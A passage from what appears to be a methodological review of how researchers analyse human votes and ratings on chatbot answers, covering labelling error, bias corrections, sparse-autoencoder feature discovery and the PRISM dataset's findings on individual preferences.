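The 62.86% for people corresponds to a weight of about 0.53, so having fewer severe errors multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.7. The 76.19% for GPT-4-Turbo corresponds to a weight of 1.16, which multiplies the odds by 3.2. Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced models are. But GPT-4-Turbo is an outlier, since the highest of the other 31 models is only 2.4 percentage points above people.

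GPT-4-Turbo labelled the errors as well as voting on the answers. If it misclassified a correct answer as false, it would probably both record a severe error and vote against the answer. Such mistakes strengthen the link between its labels and its own votes but weaken their link to people's votes. This could account for some of the 13-point gap.

Inconsistent voting could also contribute. The human votes come from many people with different tastes, whereas Li and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders of the answers. The regression reproduces 86.8% of GPT-4-Turbo's choices and 78.1% of people's. More random votes shrink every weight in a logistic regression, so a smaller weight for errors need not mean that people care less about errors relative to other properties.

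### Admitting limits and supporting the user's stance

In nine of the 11 groups of prompts (the ten scenarios and the unsafe prompts), admitting limits was among the three least-liked properties. The dislike was especially clear for unsafe prompts and for communication, which covers small talk and value judgements. The label applies when a chatbot states that it cannot do something or admits a mistake, so on unsafe prompts it will often mark a refusal. The voters had written those prompts themselves and presumably wanted an answer. The finding therefore mostly reflects how Arena's visitors in 2023 reacted when that year's chatbots declined a request. We can't infer from it how people would react to a chatbot that answers the question and adds that it is unsure of one detail.

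Among the 388 prompts with a subjective stance, supporting that stance was the property people liked most. GPT-4-Turbo preferred an absence of severe errors. Li and colleagues call people's preference sycophancy, meaning they like answers that agree with the user. But in the Paris example, the "stances" were wishes to eat vegan food and avoid museums, and an answer that respects them is just following instructions. The weight therefore combines a preference for agreement with a preference for following instructions. The separate property for satisfying constraints removes only part of the preference for following instructions.

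Li and colleagues also tried to use their results to win votes. They instructed four chatbots to favour either the three best-liked or the three least-liked properties for each scenario, and two of the researchers judged the answers to 80 questions against a fixed set of reference answers. Asking for the best-liked properties raised win rates by 0 to 3.75 points, which is well within chance for 80 questions, while asking for the least-liked ones lowered them by 2.5 to 20 points. The judges seemed to dislike the least-liked properties, or something that came with them. But such instructions also change much else about an answer, so this test doesn't show which properties caused the losses.

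### How accurate are the labels?

Four of the researchers checked GPT-4-Turbo's labels on 50 random pairs. They agreed with 93.1% of the basic ratings and 85.1% of the detected errors, and found that it had caught every error in 90 of the 100 answers. These figures probably overstate the labels' accuracy, because the checkers saw each label before deciding whether to accept it. Someone who sees a politeness rating of 3 may find it reasonable even if they would have chosen 2. Comparing the model's labels with labels that people had made independently would have been a stricter test.

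Even if the true accuracy were 93.1%, the regression would contain many errors because it uses the difference between two ratings. If mistakes in the two ratings were independent, at least one rating would be wrong in 13% of pairs. High accuracy is even less informative for rare properties such as humour. The checkers accepted 98 of 100 humour ratings, but a labeller that rated every answer 0 might have done about as well. They also checked only ten stances and no empathy ratings.

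Another test is to keep the votes and change the labeller. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* for rationales, the explanations that chatbots give for their answers. They took 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations with human votes. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo 32B each scored the rationales on 12 attributes, and the three lead researchers scored a random sample. The team then trained a set of decision trees to predict the votes from the scores, and used SHAP to find the most influential attributes. SHAP divides a prediction among the attributes by adding them in different orders and averaging each one's contribution.

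Correctness was among the top five attributes for every labeller on both datasets, so its importance doesn't seem to depend on who assigns the scores. Other results varied with the labeller. On the Arena questions, plausibility ranked first with GPT-4o's scores, but completeness ranked first with the researchers' own. On MT-Bench, conciseness counted against a rationale with GPT-4o's scores and in its favour with Gemini's. The votes were the same in each comparison, so a reader with only one set of scores could easily have mistaken a labeller's quirk for a voter preference. With 80 questions, chance may also explain part of the disagreement.

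### How errors in one label affect other weights

If GPT-4-Turbo misses some severe errors at random, its label captures only part of the real difference between two answers, and the label's weight will usually be too small. The votes still reflect the missed errors, so the analysis attributes some of their effect to other properties that go with accuracy. If accurate answers tend to be clearer, for example, clarity will seem to matter more than it does. Properties that a program can measure exactly, such as word count, can easily receive too much weight in this way, at the expense of properties that a model has to judge.

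TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) explain in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that in a logistic regression, or one with several variables, random errors can exaggerate a relationship as well as hide it. The common assumption that they can only hide a relationship holds for a linear regression with a single variable.

Errors that depend on another property do more predictable damage. Suppose that voters care about accuracy $C$ with a weight of 1 and ignore fluency $F$, but that the labeller is too generous to fluent answers and records $C^*=C+0.3F$. The true log-odds are then

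$$C = C^*-0.3F.$$

A regression on the recorded labels gives fluency a weight of −0.3, so voters seem to dislike fluent writing even though they are indifferent to it. If voters instead make the same mistake as the labeller and take fluent answers to be more accurate than they are, their votes follow $C^*$. The regression then gives accuracy a weight of 1 and fluency a weight of zero. Fluency still won votes, but the accuracy label already includes its effect.

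TeBlunthuis and colleagues found this kind of distortion in real data. Google's Perspective classifier labelled toxic comments on news sites with 92% accuracy, but it wrongly flagged comments more often when they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. They used toxicity and the number of likes to predict whether a comment mentioned race or ethnicity. When they used the classifier's labels instead of human ones, the estimate for likes was misleading, even though the like counts were exact. In a simulation where the labelling errors were correlated with the outcome, a classifier with 74% accuracy gave an estimate with the wrong sign. Estimates based on GPT-4-Turbo's votes may have a similar problem when GPT-4-Turbo also labelled the pairs.

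### Correcting the weights with a human-labelled sample

Researchers can correct these biases by having people label a random sample of the pairs. Two well-known methods do this for studies where the machine's label is the outcome. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, design-based supervised learning. In its simulation, uncorrected labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. The other is the regression method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Studies of votes differ because the outcome is the vote, which the researcher knows, and the uncertain labels are the explanatory variables.

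Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, cover this case with an older estimator, which Chen and Chen published in 2000 and which they call Predict-Then-Debias. The researcher fits the same regression three times: to the pairs that have only machine labels, to the human-labelled sample using its machine labels, and to that sample again using its human labels. The corrected weights are

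$$\hat\alpha=\hat\alpha_{\text{machine, rest}}+\left(\hat\alpha_{\text{human, sample}}-\hat\alpha_{\text{machine, sample}}\right).$$

The term in brackets estimates how far the machine labels move each weight. Here is an invented example with 5,000 pairs, 500 of which people have labelled:

| Regression | Fewer severe errors | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels, other 4,500 pairs | 0.50 | 0.30 |
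| Machine labels, 500-pair sample | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Human labels, 500-pair sample | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Corrected weight | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The correction more than halves the weight for length, even though the program had counted every word correctly. The uncorrected weight had included some of the effect of errors that the language model missed.

The corrected weights approach the values that human labels would give on all the pairs, however poor the machine labels are. Better machine labels make them more precise. In the simplest case, with a proportion $\pi$ of the pairs labelled by people and the best weighting of the machine results, the variance relative to using the human labels alone is

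$$1-(1-\pi)\,r^2,$$

where $r$ measures how closely each pair's influence on the estimate agrees under the two sets of labels. With $\pi=0.1$ and $r=0.8$ this is 0.42, so the interval is about 35% narrower. With $r=0.5$ it is only 12% narrower. To get the intervals, Kluger and colleagues draw bootstrap samples and repeat all three regressions on each. In tests on housing, forest, protein and census data, their 90% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, or slightly more often.

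Li and colleagues' check of 50 pairs could not serve as the human-labelled sample because it is too small to estimate 29 weights and the checkers did not label the answers independently. Labelling 500 pairs from scratch would take up to 28,000 judgements, not counting length, though a researcher worried about only a few labels could restrict the work to those. Dropping the Laplace prior would also be better for this purpose, since it shrinks weights more in the small sample than in the large one.

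People make labelling mistakes too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second stage in which experts review a random subset of the human-labelled sample. The experts' decisions are used to correct the human labels, which are then used to correct the machine's. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10–17% compared with using only the experts' decisions, as long as the ordinary human labels contained useful information. This method is also designed for labelled outcomes, so researchers would have to adapt it to studies of votes. None of these corrections deals with confounders, which would bias the weights even if every label were perfect.

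### Safety, behaviour and surface features in clinicians' votes

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026) is a study of medical answers that relies mainly on human labels. Clinicians compared two chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbots had written them, and rated each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. Elhassan and colleagues sorted the properties into three groups and fitted a separate logistic regression to each, using 5,168 votes with complete data. They summarised the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that predicts no better than a coin toss and 1 for one that predicts every vote with certainty.

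| Properties in the regression | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Safety: accuracy, harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Behaviour: refusing, advising the user to seek care | 0.0002 |
| Surface: length, clarity, completeness | 0.588 |
| All of them | 0.731 |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features outweigh safety, accounting for 51.6% of the explained preference against 48.3%. But they calculate these shares by adding up the fits of three separate regressions, which largely explain the same votes. The three fits sum to 1.14, far more than the full regression's 0.731. Adding all the other properties to the surface features raises the fit by 0.143, and adding all the others to the safety ratings raises it by 0.180. The remaining 0.41 (approximately) could belong to either group, because safe and accurate answers also tended to get high ratings for clarity and completeness.

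Calling completeness a surface feature is also odd in medicine, where a clinician has good reason to reject an answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction.

The votes seldom went against the clinicians' own safety ratings. The chosen answer had the lower rating for harmlessness in 4.0% of votes and for accuracy in 2.1%. Elhassan and colleagues report that 46.0% of votes went to an answer that was no more harmless than the other, but in most of these the two answers were rated equally harmless. When the harmlessness ratings differed, the vote went to the safer answer 93% of the time. This agreement may be overstated, because the same person voted and gave the ratings, and a clinician who prefers one answer may rate it higher on everything.

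Clinicians may have cared about refusals despite the tiny figure for behaviour. Elhassan and colleagues detected refusals with text-matching rules, which flagged no more than about 5% of answers in any reported group. A property that rare can explain little of the overall variation in votes, even if it decides nearly every contest in which it appears.

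## Features discovered from the data: What's In My Human Feedback?

Li and colleagues could weigh only the 29 properties they had thought of. If voters cared about something else, the regression would miss it or attribute its effect to listed properties that tended to occur with it. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, warn that researchers who fix their categories before looking at the texts will miss important concepts. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start without a list. Using a method they first released in October 2025, they find differences that recur across many pairs of answers, have a language model describe each one, and then check which predict the votes.

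Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets and concentrated on five: Chatbot Arena; PRISM and Community Alignment, in which people talked to chatbots about values; HH-RLHF, which contains judgements that Anthropic collected about helpfulness and harmlessness; and a dataset of Reddit comments. They tried to remove prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, because correctness may be the main influence on those votes and their method is unlikely to detect it.

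### Turning two answers into a few numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI model that computes 1,536 numbers for each answer. They subtracted answer B's embedding from answer A's. The result is a feature difference like those in earlier sections, except that nobody can say what any one of the numbers stands for.

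To get readable features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the input from the code. In a sparse one, most entries of the code must be zero. Here the code has 32 entries, about four of which are non-zero for a typical pair. The reconstruction is roughly

$$e_A-e_B\approx\sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\,d_j,$$

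where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the embeddings, $d_j$ is a direction that is the same for every pair, and $z_j$ is how far this pair differs along it. With only about four directions available per pair, the network does best if each direction captures a difference that turns up again and again.

Suppose one direction corresponds to lists and another to refusals. If answer A uses lists and answer B refuses the request, the code might contain 1.8 for lists, −2.3 for refusals and zeros nearly everywhere else. The sign shows which answer has more of the feature. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive values, but Movva and colleagues found that a network with this restriction learned the same concept twice, once for A and once for B.

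*What's In My Human Feedback?* uses 32 features because longer codes contained more near-duplicates and predicted the votes no better. Answers differ in more than 32 ways, however. On Community Alignment, a 128-entry code produced 72 distinct features that a language model could describe, compared with 24 for the 32-entry code.

### Putting the features into words

For each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs with especially large values and described what distinguished the answers. It did this five times with different pairs. GPT-5 mini then used each description to judge 300 new pairs, recording +1 if the description fitted answer A better, −1 if it fitted B better and 0 if it fitted neither. Movva and colleagues call the correlation between these labels and the feature's actual values the description's fidelity. They kept the description with the highest fidelity, and dropped the feature if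 that correlation was not significant after correcting for testing many features.

On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed with the autoencoder, but only 4.9 passed with principal components, a standard way of summarising many numbers with a few.

However, with 300 pairs and 32 tests, a description needs a correlation of only about 0.18 to pass, and the average fidelity was 0.33. Labels with three possible values can't track a continuous number perfectly, but many descriptions must still be rough. Movva and colleagues recommend treating them as a starting point and reading examples. Language models also both write and check the descriptions. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) argues that such claims about how texts differ need human labels to validate them.

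Movva and colleagues also repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF, once with another embedding model and once with a different random starting point. Both runs found similar features, though some of the matches are loose. For example, a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act corresponds to one for brief answers without specific details.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

None of the steps so far use the votes. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary between the two answers a dataset's measurable preferences, and the features that predict the vote its expressed preferences. The first term is slightly misleading because it describes the answers, not anyone's tastes, but the distinction is useful. If both answers to each prompt reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, voters never choose between the two sets of values.

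If $z_j$ is zero in every pair, then $\beta_j z_j$ is also zero, so every value of the regression coefficient $\beta_j$ fits the votes equally well and more votes wouldn't help. The effects of rare features are nearly as hard to estimate. A feature that differs in 1% of 10,000 pairs leaves 100 informative votes, only enough to estimate a win rate to within about ten percentage points.

Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the answers they compared vary in different ways. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt under an instruction to express diverse values. Those answers differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or discuss social justice. Developers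 can check how answers differ before they pay anyone to vote.

A feature's absence from the list is weaker evidence, because the autoencoder keeps only the main differences that the embeddings capture. Answers could vary in accuracy, for example, without any of the 32 features reflecting it.

### What a change of 19 points means

To find the expressed preferences, Movva and colleagues fit a separate logistic regression for each feature:

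$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\ell)}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the difference in word count, $\gamma$ is its coefficient and $\alpha$ is a constant. To make the results easier to read, *What's In My Human Feedback?* refits the regression using only the sign of $z_j$, leaving out pairs where $z_j$ is zero. It then reports the difference in A's predicted chance of winning between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where B has more, at the same difference in length.

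A change of 19 points should raise the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 59.5%, not 69%. Movva and colleagues shuffled which answer was A, so the two predictions should be near mirror images, about 59.5% and 40.5%. The last column below shows the converted figures for some of the largest estimates on Arena.

| Feature on Arena | Change, in points | Pairs where it is active | Answer with the feature wins about |
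|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown formatting | +19 | 45% | 59.5% |
| Avoids sexual or intimate role play | −14 | 9% | 43% |
| Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% | 39.5% |
| Refuses the request | −31 | 16% | 34.5% |

In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one chatbot had typically refused a toxic request and the other had complied. Voters almost always chose the one that complied. Li and colleagues had found a similar dislike of "admitting limits" in Arena's 2023 votes.

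The refusal label isn't exact. The feature is active in 16% of pairs, but Movva and colleagues found explicit refusals in only 8.8% when they used a language model to look for them. At least two fifths of the pairs behind the −31 estimate therefore seem to contain no explicit refusal, and perhaps contain evasive answers instead. Removing the pairs with explicit refusals didn't change the estimate for avoiding sexual content, so a dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain that estimate.

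Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original votes and 25% for guessing. Its other scores barely changed. Because the researchers changed the votes directly, the result is good evidence that those votes had led reward models to favour unsafe answers, though it doesn't show why people cast them.

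### Opposite preferences in different datasets

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features don't correspond across datasets. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues chose 12 fairly general features and had GPT-5 mini label them in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes were associated with winning on Reddit and Arena and with losing in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was associated with winning on Arena, but it had the most negative estimate of the 12 features in PRISM.

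Arena's greater preference for humour may reflect its prompts and answers as well as its voters, because the datasets differ in all three. PRISM's organisers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to misfire. The Reddit data don't contain pairwise votes; Movva and colleagues instead used pairs of comments in which one had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other.

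In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability has an estimate of −34 points. Few researchers would have listed this feature in advance. The voters were probably rejecting irrelevant lectures rather than concern for the environment, since 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one example, someone asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and an answer opens by insisting that sustainability should come first. A reward model trained on these votes could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

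The method cannot easily avoid this kind of mistake because it embeds the answers without the prompt, so no feature directly measures whether a remark is relevant. Adding the prompt made little difference to prediction on average, but on HH-RLHF, letting the prompt interact with the answer raised the accuracy measure described below from 0.647 to 0.674.

Averages can also hide disagreement between voters. In Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists has the most negative estimate of any feature, at −48 points. But when Movva and colleagues let this feature's coefficient vary by voter, they estimated that 18% of the voters prefer prose.

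### How much of the vote the features predict

Movva and colleagues tested the features together by putting them all in one regression and measuring its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random winning answer above a random losing one (0.5 for guessing). For comparison, they trained a reward model, which takes the full text as input and can use any pattern in it.

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model |
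|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

On Arena, the 32 features predict votes almost as well as the reward model. On HH-RLHF, they achieve only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so they miss most of what predicts those votes. These figures come from the features' numerical values, apparently including features whose descriptions failed the fidelity test. The descriptions alone would probably predict the votes less well.

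The second test used the reasons that Community Alignment's voters wrote for their choices. In 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 checked whether a voter's explanation mentioned any of the pair's active features. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when it checked four inactive features instead. The gap shows that the method often finds differences that people notice. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because GPT-5 was instructed to ignore direction. For example, a feature for avoiding talk of AI would match both a voter who enjoyed the discussion of AI and one who hated it.

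Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated 47 of the features that predicted votes. By majority, they found all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

### Shared credit and missing controls

The autoencoder is trained without the votes, so it can't pick out features because they fit the votes by chance. Egami, Fong and colleagues explain that analysts who develop categories and estimate effects on the same data can mistake noise for a finding, even with good intentions, because patterns in text are so easy to justify afterwards. They recommend developing the categories on one part of the data and using the rest once, for estimation. Learning the features without the votes removes much of this danger, but the largest of 32 estimates will still tend to be somewhat too large, and fresh votes would give a fairer figure.

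A bigger problem is that each regression controls only for length, so a feature's estimate can include the effects of correlated features, as happened with bold and headers when Zilinskas and colleagues tested them one at a time. In Community Alignment, for example, the estimate of −48 points for prose instead of lists clearly overlaps with the −35 points for prose without an outline or letter template. When Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into joint regressions, 47 of the 50 stayed significant. Most of the features are therefore more than duplicates, but the size of each estimate could still change considerably.

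Holding length fixed also makes some estimates hard to interpret. On Reddit, the feature described as long and detailed explanations or personal anecdotes has an estimate of +29 points, while the feature described as detailed answers of several sentences with explanations has −10. The descriptions may miss what distinguishes the two features, or the regression may be comparing wordy answers with terse ones of equal length, which hardly exist.

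"What's In My Human Feedback?" also doesn't include scores for the chatbots. Leaving these out more than doubled the estimate for bold in the French data, so the +19 points for Markdown on Arena may be partly because good chatbots use a lot of it. Community Alignment doesn't have this problem, since a single model wrote all the answers.

Movva and colleagues state in a footnote that they can't be sure the features causally affect people's preferences, and that a model can learn a feature from the votes either way. In the tables of the October 2025 version, they counted features that "affect preference". They changed this to the more careful "predict preference" in the 2026 version.

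A causal interpretation would need much stronger assumptions. In the framework of Egami and colleagues, readers must be assigned texts at random, every combination of features must be possible, and anything else in the texts that affects readers' responses must be unrelated to those features. Their example is a candidate's biography that mentions military service. If some versions also say that the candidate was dishonourably discharged, the estimated effect of service includes the effect of the discharge. The reward model's higher AUC shows that the 32 features leave out something relevant to the votes, but not whether what is missing tends to occur with those features.

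Researchers could reduce confounding by using the other discovered features as controls. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) applies this approach to other kinds of text and recovers simulated effects more accurately than the alternatives it tests. The approach still relies on overlap and on features that capture the confounders, and these embeddings probably don't capture whether a response is correct.

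### Proposing principles in words

A language model can also propose features directly. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show a model a pair of answers and the vote, and ask it for principles that would explain the choice, such as selecting the more polite answer. They group similar principles, keep one from each group, and have the model apply each one to every pair. They then discard principles that predict more votes wrong than right or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. The remaining principles form a short "constitution", which they test by asking a model to follow it and reproduce the votes.

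This test works best when the votes differ from the model's default judgements. Findeis and colleagues reversed people's votes on 648 AlpacaEval pairs and derived principles from half of them. With those principles, GPT-4o agreed with 61% of the reversed votes in the other half, compared with 34% without them. On the original votes, adding principles didn't improve on GPT-4o's default judgements, which already resembled the voters'. A model can therefore reproduce ordinary votes well even with a poor list of principles, by relying on its default judgements.

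Some of the results agree with Movva and colleagues'. On Arena, the answer with a numbered list won 62.3% of the contests where that principle applied. The principle of favouring neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the relevant votes in PRISM but 40.8% on Arena. These rates don't control for length or chatbot. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show causality and that several constitutions may explain the same votes equally well.

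Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features from each method per dataset. With length held fixed, 43 of their 50 features were significant, against 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI's principles were more general, and on Arena none mentioned Markdown or unsafe answers. But Findeis and colleagues found the preference for numbered lists on Arena when they started from 400 candidate principles, so the limit of ten may partly explain the omission.

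Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, have a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option without seeing what anyone chose. They argue that common sense can help decide between explanations that fit the same choices. For example, a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, not names that come early in the alphabet. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, models restricted to such reasons predicted new choices better than models restricted to random combinations of features. The drawback for studying votes is that people may be swayed by something nobody would offer as a reason.

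### Checking whether a feature's scores are identified

A discovered feature is useful only if the data determine how much of it each answer has. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, published a method in October 2026 that tests for this. A language model compares two texts, names the features on which they differ and says which text is stronger on each. A second step merges these remarks into a shared list. Arnaudo and colleagues then estimate a score for every text on every feature. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two texts' scores on one feature, their model is

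$$P(\text{mentioned})=\sigma\big(f(\Delta)+\gamma\big),\qquad P(\text{first text stronger}\mid\text{mentioned})=\sigma(\Delta+b),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $f$ grows with the size of the difference in either direction. The constant $\gamma$ allows for features that the language model likes to mention, and $b$ for a bias towards the text it reads first. Silence is informative too, since it suggests that the two texts are similar on that feature.

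Scores are identified if no other set of scores would fit the comparisons equally well. Arnaudo and colleagues calculate a condition number for each feature, which is large when quite different scores would fit almost as well. They also calculate a reliability coefficient, the share of the spread in scores that reflects real differences between texts instead of estimation error. They drop features that fail either check. In a test on 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered all 16 relevant qualities they had planted.

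They haven't applied it to chatbot votes, but the checks would be useful there. If a feature had a reliability of 0.5, half the variance in its scores would be noise, and a simple regression would shrink its coefficient by about half. The checks don't test whether a feature's effect on the vote is identified, which also requires overlap.

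## PRISM: differences between voters and the reasons they give

Nearly every estimate so far is an average over voters. Compar:IA's data don't identify voters, so the data can't show how much voters differ. PRISM links each person's judgements. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked them what they wanted from an AI, and then had them talk to chatbots and rate the answers. In October 2026, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compared the stated wishes of 1,396 of these people with their ratings of 29,347 answers from 21 chatbots.

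### From ratings to differences

PRISM contains ratings, not votes, and they date from late 2023. Participants wrote a prompt, read answers from up to four chatbots, and placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them. The reanalysis uses only these opening answers for its main regression:

$$\text{rating}=\alpha_{\text{conversation}}+\mu_{\text{chatbot}}+\pi_{\text{position}}+\sum_f\beta_f x_f+\text{noise}.$$

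Each conversation has its own constant $\alpha$, which covers everything its answers share. This constant cancels when we subtract the equation for answer B from the equation for answer A, as the prompt and voter terms do in a pairwise vote. The result is the difference in chatbot scores plus the feature differences, in rating points instead of log-odds. Unlike votes, ratings also record how strongly someone prefers an answer, so people who use the whole slider influence the estimates more than people who stay near the middle.

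The coefficients below are in rating points for a difference of one standard deviation between answers to the same prompt.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautious phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length ranks first again, but these answers were short. Kirk and colleagues told the chatbots to use no more than 50 words so that length wouldn't sway people, and the median answer had 57. We can't assume that the same preference holds between answers of 500 and 1,000 words. The last coefficient combines refusals with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", which people may not dislike equally. In their own regression, Kirk and colleagues found that such phrases lowered scores less than refusals did.

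As on Arena, some of the length coefficient may reflect detail. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later to compare four newer models. Each additional 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant chose it. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score the answers for specificity from 1 to 10. With length and three other traits held fixed, each additional point of specificity was associated with 4.88 more rating points, so people reward more than length.

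The coefficients in the reanalysis depend on the request, as they did for code blocks in the French votes. The length coefficient is 1.38 points higher when the prompt is one standard deviation longer, and 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones. The penalty for refusals is 1.18 points smaller on controversial subjects. Perhaps people are more willing to accept a chatbot declining to argue about abortion than refusing to give a recipe. Differences between participants probably don't explain the contrast between types of conversation, because PRISM asked everyone to hold two of each type.

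### Averages in ratings and votes

Ratings and votes can lead to opposite conclusions when people differ in how much they care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a few need the grant badly.

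Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers an answer's value by 1 point for 80% of students and raises it by 20 points for the rest. The average change is

$$0.2\times 20-0.8\times 1=+3.2\text{ points}.$$

A regression on ratings would therefore give the mention a positive coefficient. But if everyone votes for the answer they prefer, the answer with the mention wins only 20% of the time, and a regression on votes gives a coefficient of −1.39. Both coefficients are correct summaries, but the second doesn't reflect who cared most, because votes don't record strength of preference.

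Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when voters differ in ways the data don't record, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. They also prove that no method can always recover how answers rank by average value from votes alone, however many votes there are. Ratings can recover this ranking only if 20 points mean about the same to everyone, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider scores are hard to compare between people.

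### Estimating one person's weights

The reanalysis estimates how much each feature's coefficient varies between participants and between conversations with the same participant. It first divides ratings by each person's usual spread, so that people who use more of the slider don't appear to have stronger tastes. On this scale, the average coefficient for length is 0.23 and its standard deviation between people is 0.17. If the coefficients follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things equal. The reanalysis also detected stable differences between people for refusals, coherence, informational density (numbers and names per 100 words), and lists and headings.

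Identifying those 9% is much harder. The median participant held six conversations with four answers in each, which gives 18 independent comparisons from which to estimate 12 coefficients. The coefficient for length also varies as much between one person's conversations as it does between people. When the researchers estimated each person's coefficients separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets had an average correlation of only 0.021.

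This result does not rule out stable tastes. When the researchers simulated data in which people differed as much as the main analysis suggests, the correlation for length was still only 0.044. If that figure is right, the standard formula for lengthening a test implies that someone would need to hold about 65 conversations before their estimated length coefficient was half signal and half noise. However, the evidence for stable differences depends on the statistical model, and a cruder method with fewer assumptions could not distinguish the variation in length coefficients from zero.

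Personal information therefore adds little to prediction in these data. The pooled regression ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Adding the best kind of personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while replacing the pooled regression with a more flexible one raised it by 1.11. PRISM-X trained models and similarly found that most of the gain over the untuned model came from pooled data. Participants chose the untuned model's opening answer in 22.0% of trials, compared with 28.5% for a model trained on everyone's ratings together and 31.8% for a model trained on their own past ratings.

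### Three measures of the same attribute

Before they saw any answers, participants rated how important seven attributes were to them, including being "factual and informative". One might expect people who put factuality first to reward factual answers more. To test this, the reanalysis lets the coefficient on attribute $k$ depend on a person's stated priority:

$$\text{coefficient for person } i=\beta_k+\gamma_k S_{ik}.$$

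Here $S_{ik}$ is how important person $i$ considers the attribute relative to the other six, in standard deviations. If $\gamma_k$ is positive, people who give the attribute higher priority also reward it more.

The result depends on how the researchers measure the attribute in an answer. They tried a single text feature, a weighted combination of all 12 features, and other people's opinions of the chatbot that wrote the answer. The last two columns give the average $\gamma$ over the seven attributes.

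| Measure | For "factual and informative" | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text feature | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Weighted features | All 12 features, weighted to predict how factual people found an answer | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Perceived profile | How factual other participants found that chatbot's answers | 0.93 | 0.85 |

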